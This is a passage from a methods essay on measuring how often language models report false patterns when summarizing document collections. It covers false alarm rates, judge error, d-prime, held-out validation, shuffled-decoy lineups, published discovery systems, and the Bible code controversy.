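The number-series experiment showed that wording can greatly change the false alarm rate, so the test needs several prompts. Testers could ask the model whether the reports show any pattern, what their main themes are, or what the hidden connection between them is. Each question would come with and without a no-pattern option, making six prompts. The test should also cover different collection sizes, such as 40, 120 and 400 reports, and compare processing all the reports in a single pass with summarizing them in batches and merging the summaries.

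Combining every prompt, collection size and method would give 36 versions of the task. With four signal strengths, 100 collections at each strength and five runs per collection, testing them all would require 72,000 answers. A smaller plan is to try all six prompts on 40 reports in a single pass, then use one prompt for the other five combinations of size and method, which reduces the total to 22,000. Using the same collections for every prompt makes the comparisons more precise, since a difference can't come from one prompt having received easier reports.

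Each collection size needs its own table for the perfect counter. In a collection of 400 reports with the same proportions, 120 describe split seals, and a link of the same relative strength is much less likely to arise by chance. If the number of planted reports stays the same instead, the link almost disappears among the other reports. A fall in a model's hit rate as collections grow is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the perfect counter's rate would fall.

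Running the model five times on each corpus shows whether it gives the same answer each time, but the repeated runs don't count as separate corpora. If a model reports a link in all five runs for six of 20 null corpora, 30 of its 100 answers will be false alarms, but the estimate of how often it would report false links in new corpora is still based on only 20 cases.

Before the first run, the researchers need a written rule for what counts as reporting a pattern. "Harrow's seals split more often" clearly counts, and "faults vary by station" doesn't. A hedged answer such as "Harrow may merit a closer look" should probably count if a manager would reasonably call Harrow after reading it. Deciding this after seeing the results would let the researchers choose their own false alarm rate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated way of setting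 rules in advance. For each hypothesis, an agent fixes its statistical test and null baseline before generating any queries, and can't change them in later rounds. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 100 would avoid some of the difficulty with hedged answers, and would allow the overlap measure that Rewolinski and colleagues used on tables.

A model judge could apply the rule to thousands of answers, but its errors matter most when false alarms are rare. Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of the answers that report a link and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the true false alarm rate is t, the measured rate is

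0.95t + 0.05(1 − t).

A true rate of 30% is measured as 32%, which is harmless, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%. People can grade a random sample of answers to estimate the judge's two error rates, then solve the equation for t. The judge shouldn't know which collections are null, but o3 knew when it graded the number series.

A program could replace the judge if the model gave the supplier, the fault and the report numbers in a fixed form. But a form with a space for the supplier implies that one of the suppliers matters. It would be safer to let the model answer freely, then ask it in a second request to put its answer into the form.

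### Themes that fit any collection

"Ageing equipment and uneven maintenance" would describe almost any set of pump reports, so it shouldn't count as a hit, even though it isn't a false claim about Harrow.

One way to catch such themes is to test whether a blind reader can match them to their collections. The reader gets a theme and five sets of pump reports, and has to pick the set that produced the theme. Over 20 themes, a reader who guessed would average four correct matches and would get eight or more only about 3% of the time. This is an untested suggestion, although Heap and colleagues scored feature labels on a similar principle.

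In this test, a theme that mentions Harrow is easy to match if only one set contains that name, so some of the alternatives should be copies of the same collection with details exchanged. A reader could then match "Harrow's seals split more often" only by finding the copy in which it is true. This takes a lot of counting, but a program with the table of contents could do it.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, offer a numerical score that has a similar effect. Their task is to describe how one collection differs from another, and they define the validity of a description as

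V = share of texts in collection A that fit it − share of texts in collection B that fit it.

If 38 of 40 reports in each collection mention worn equipment, V is zero, so a true but generic theme scores zero. The result depends on the comparison collection, B. Worn equipment might be distinctive if B described new stations, so B should match what the reader already expects.

A high V doesn't make a theme useful. In Zhong and colleagues' example of comparing essays with high and low marks, "achieves higher scores" would have a nearly perfect V but explain nothing. So they also rate each description's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 2.

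### What an alert is worth

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and the base rate is 5%. Of 1,000 real collections, 50 would contain a link and 950 would not.

| | Model reports a link | Model reports no link |
|---|---|---|
| 50 collections with a link | 45 | 5 |
| 950 collections without one | 285 | 665 |

Only 45 of the 330 alerts are correct, or about 14%. A negative answer is much more reliable, since fewer than 1% of the collections without an alert contain a link (5 out of 670). The model could therefore be useful for deciding which files to read first, but its alerts are far too unreliable to be grounds for accusing anyone. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same hit rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 4.7% (45/950).

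The base rate is often the least certain of these numbers. If a fifth of the collections contained a link, 43% of the same model's alerts would be correct. Terrorist plots are far rarer than that, so most alerts about them would be false even if the model made few mistakes on each file.

Hit and false alarm rates also depend both on how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of collection and on how readily it answers yes. Signal detection theory separates these factors. It assumes that each collection produces a score and that the model reports a link whenever the score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores for each kind of collection follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width.

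If 90% of the collections with a link pass the threshold, it must lie 1.28 standard deviations below their average. If 30% of the null corpora pass it, it must lie 0.52 standard deviations above theirs. The distance between the averages, called d-prime, is therefore

d′ = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.8.

A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have a d′ of zero. A neutral threshold would lie halfway between the averages, 0.90 above the average for the null corpora. This model's threshold is 0.38 lower, so the model leans towards reporting a link.

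Suppose a no-pattern option changes the model's hit rate to 70% and its false alarm rate to 10%. The threshold is then 0.52 standard deviations below the average for real links and 1.28 above the average for cases without one, so d′ is still 1.8. The model has become more cautious but no better at recognizing a link. The added caution is still useful at a base rate of 5%, because 27% of the alerts would then be correct (35 out of 130). But the model now misses ten of the 45 real links it found before, and only a higher d′ would reduce both missed links and false alarms. Published comparisons of prompts often give only one of the two rates, which isn't enough to tell whether a prompt made the model more cautious or better at recognizing links.

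The bell curves are only an approximation, and d′ is infinite if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Small tests produce such rates easily. A model that gives no false alarms in 100 null corpora looks perfect, but a model with a true rate of p would do the same with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. If 5% of corpora contained a real pattern and the model detected 90% of those, a 3% rate would still produce about 28 false alarms for every 45 correct ones. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 null corpora with no false alarms.

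### Testing a theme on documents the model hasn't seen

Nobody has a list of the links present in a real collection. One remedy is to have the model propose a theme from some of the documents and then test the theme on the rest.

For several years, systems that compare two groups of texts have used roughly the same method, in which one model proposes differences and another checks them against the texts. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 read five texts from each group and complete a sentence about the difference between them. They repeated this with different texts until they had 60 descriptions. A second model then ranked the descriptions by checking each one on 400 random pairs of texts. On 54 pairs of groups with known differences, a small version of GPT-3 named something close to the right difference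 7% of the time without the check and 31% with it. A larger model with extra training reached 76%.

The system also identified a difference that researchers had overlooked in SUBJ, a collection many of them used to test whether models could recognize subjective writing. It described one half as movie reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is how SUBJ's creators had built it.

For the 2023 system, Zhong and colleagues set aside half of every collection for testing. The system produced 3,296 descriptions across 675 comparisons, such as one between airline reviews by first-class and economy passengers. People checked 21 of the descriptions on held-out texts, and 13 passed a test designed to keep the false discovery rate below 10%. The researchers had picked those 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so the other 3,275 may well contain a larger share of false patterns.

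The descriptions that passed were weaker than they had first appeared. For example, the model estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common for low-cost flights, but people reading held-out reviews found a difference of 16 points. All five results that the paper discusses in detail shrank in this way. This may be partly because the model misjudged individual reviews, but selection probably contributed too. The system kept the descriptions that looked best on the first half of the data, and some of them looked good by luck.

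Zhong and colleagues also planted known differences in 300 pairs of artificial collections, with the signal in 60% to 100% of the texts. GPT-4 named the right difference 27% of the time when the system checked its proposals and 8% when it didn't. Both systems used models that are now outdated. Every artificial pair contained a difference, so the test could not measure how often the system would invent one.

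The HypotheSAEs method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order. A sparse autoencoder splits the texts into features, and a regression selects the features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. GPT-4o then reads examples and describes each selected feature. As in the gene system that ran its statistical tests first, this order gives the language model less opportunity to invent a relation.

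Of 60 descriptions that HypotheSAEs proposed for headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches, 45 were significant on held-out texts. Three rival methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant descriptions. Chance can't explain the 45, because Movva and colleagues set the significance threshold for each description at 0.25%, and only 0.15 would be expected to pass if all 60 were false.

Some of the 15 descriptions that failed may still be real patterns. The test put all the descriptions for a dataset into one regression, so two with nearly the same meaning could each look unnecessary. A description could also pass without offering much insight. For restaurant ratings, one rival method produced the description that low-rated reviews express disappointment with the meal, which just restates the rating. And with 10,000 held-out reviews, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

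Small collections have the opposite problem. If the water company splits its 40 reports in half, the held-out half might contain six reports of split seals and six that name Harrow. Chance alone would produce at least three matches 22.5% of the time and at least four 3.7% of the time, so the company would need four matches to confirm the link at the usual 5% level. A planted signal of six reports would produce about 3.5 matches in each half on average, so it would often fail this test. If the link fails, the company would do better to wait for new reports than to drop the suspicion.

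Splitting the documents also works badly if they aren't independent. Copies of the same incident report, or reports by one engineer with a grudge against Harrow, could end up in both halves and confirm each other. Dividing the collection by station or by author avoids this.

As with the delivery days, a link that holds in every new batch may still have another cause. Harrow might supply mainly coastal stations, where salt water ruins the seals. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs by letting the researcher name other variables for the method to take into account when it selects features. If location is one of them, Harrow's name should lose most of its predictive value, but the researcher has to think of including it.

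### Shuffled decoys and a held-out check together

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, the published procedure most similar to the 40-report test. JANUS is designed to find which kinds of question a language model gets wrong. It combines shuffled material with held-out examples, but the patterns are in the model's errors, and no model writes a synthesis.

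JANUS starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. On half of the examples, it compares the error rate for questions that have the property with the rate for those that don't. It then shuffles the yes and no labels to create decoy properties, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. If L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of each whose difference passes a threshold, the estimated share of false patterns is

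(L/K) × D / R.

For example, if two of 100 decoys pass, we would expect about 0.8 of 41 real properties to pass by chance. If nine properties passed, the estimated false share would be about 9%, just within the 10% that JANUS allows. Each property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the other half of the examples.

Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in linked tables of staff and projects. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 7.5% when getting from a project to its code took one lookup and 65% when it took three. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains of lookups, so those five were largely the same finding. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

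To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern JANUS reported was false. The table gives the share of these audits with at least one reported pattern, before and after the held-out check, and compares JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Questions | JANUS, before | JANUS, after | Standard correction, before | Standard correction, after |
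|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue benchmark | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 benchmark | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The held-out check cut false alarms by about two-thirds or more with either method. The decoys did worse than the standard correction, partly because there were too few of them. If no decoy passes, the estimated false share is zero, even when chance could easily have produced the result. In a separate simulation on LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the final false alarm rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

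JANUS also missed most moderate patterns. When one group's true error rate was ten percentage points above the other's, it confirmed the pattern in only 1.5% to 3.7% of simulations. It confirmed the pattern in 80% of simulations only when the gap was about 36 points in two setups and 46 in the third. Its failure to confirm any patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they contained no real ones. A test on documents could easily have the same weakness, so it needs planted signals of several strengths as well as null corpora.

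### Hiding the real collection among shuffled ones

In their other procedure, the lineup, Buja and colleagues hide the plot of the real data among 19 plots of shuffled data and ask someone who has never seen it to pick the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, the chance of picking their plot is one in 20. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presents both the lineup and the Rorschach as protection against apophenia.

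Buja and colleagues give an example using daily returns on shares in the bank HSBC. They expected viewers to have trouble telling the real series for 2005 from seven shuffled ones, because the share price was calm all year. The real series for 1998 to 2005 stood out, because large movements clustered around the financial crisis of 1998 and the attacks of September 2001. When viewers can't pick out the real data in a lineup, it may only mean that the sample was too short or too calm.

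The company could make 19 copies of its real reports with the supplier names shuffled. A model would then synthesize all 20 collections in separate conversations, and a judge who didn't know which was real would rank the answers by how strong a link they reported. If the real collection ranked first, the p-value would be 1/20. If the model reported an equally strong link in eight of the 19 copies, the p-value would be 9/20, and the company could ignore the link even if it sounded persuasive.

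The exchange must not introduce inconsistencies, or the real collection will stand out because it lacks them. In one copy, for example, Barlow might supply the station while the invoice comes from Harrow's home town. Replacing every supplier's name with a code in all 20 versions, including the real one, would remove many of these clues and keep the model from relying on anything it had read about the firms.

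Several readers can sharpen the result. If two of five independent readers pick the real collection, the p-value is the chance that two or more would do so by guessing:

1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 ≈ 0.023

Five runs of one model probably share the same habits, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent readers. Different models would be better, though they may share habits too. People can take part only once, because they will recognize the real data if they see it again, but a model can start afresh each time unless the documents were in its training data.

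Counting is easier than using a lineup to check a simple link between a supplier and a fault. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites experiments in which lineups detected one variable's effect about as well as a t-test, a standard statistical test. The researchers who ran the experiments still considered lineups generally unnecessary where an ordinary test exists. Lineups are more useful for a theme such as "growing mistrust between crews and managers", which has no obvious formula.

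### The Bible code and *Moby Dick*

A dispute from the 1990s shows how a shuffled comparison can still go wrong. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) claimed that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained hidden references to rabbis who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter, and found that rabbis' names tended to appear near the dates of their birth or death. To see how close the names and dates would be by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the dates among the rabbis. They estimated that a match as close as the real one would occur by chance one time in 60,000.

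The journalist Michael Drosnin turned the idea into a bestseller full of predicted assassinations. He told *Newsweek* that he would believe his critics when they found "a message about the assassination of a prime minister encrypted in Moby Dick". In *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!*, McKay (1997) found one about the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, as well as messages about the deaths of Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King, Abraham Lincoln and several others. Such messages are harder to find in English than in Hebrew, which is usually written without vowels. Some readers concluded that Herman Melville's novel really had predicted the deaths, so McKay had to add a note explaining that the messages were all due to chance.

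*Moby Dick* served as a null corpus for prophecy, and it was enough to answer Drosnin because he had no fixed rules about what to look for. The experiment on the rabbis was harder to dismiss because it had a list of names and a statistical test. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) traced the result to the list. Each rabbi had many possible names, including nicknames, acronyms and alternative spellings, and the list contained only a fraction of them. McKay and colleagues used part of the same freedom to choose different names and got an equally impressive result from a Hebrew text of *War and Peace*.

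That showed only that the choice of names could have produced the result. To look for evidence that it had, McKay and colleagues made many small changes to the original experiment, such as writing the dates differently. If the original choices had been arbitrary, some changes should have strengthened the result and others weakened it, but the great majority weakened it. The result also depended on very few cases, and removing four of the 32 rabbis changed the odds from one in 60,000 to one in 30.

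The statistician Persi Diaconis had asked for a test on "fresh famous people", and the published result came from that second list of rabbis. The new sample didn't solve the problem, because the same team had prepared it with the same freedom over the names. The team also refused a request for a third list. Exchanging the dates couldn't correct for the team's choice of names, because every exchanged version used those same names.

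The water company would have a similar freedom if its reports mentioned "Harrow Ltd", "Harrow Seals" and "the Harrow depot", and somebody decided which of these counted as Harrow after seeing which seals had split. Someone who has read only the suppliers' names should decide this before anyone swaps the names or opens the held-out reports.
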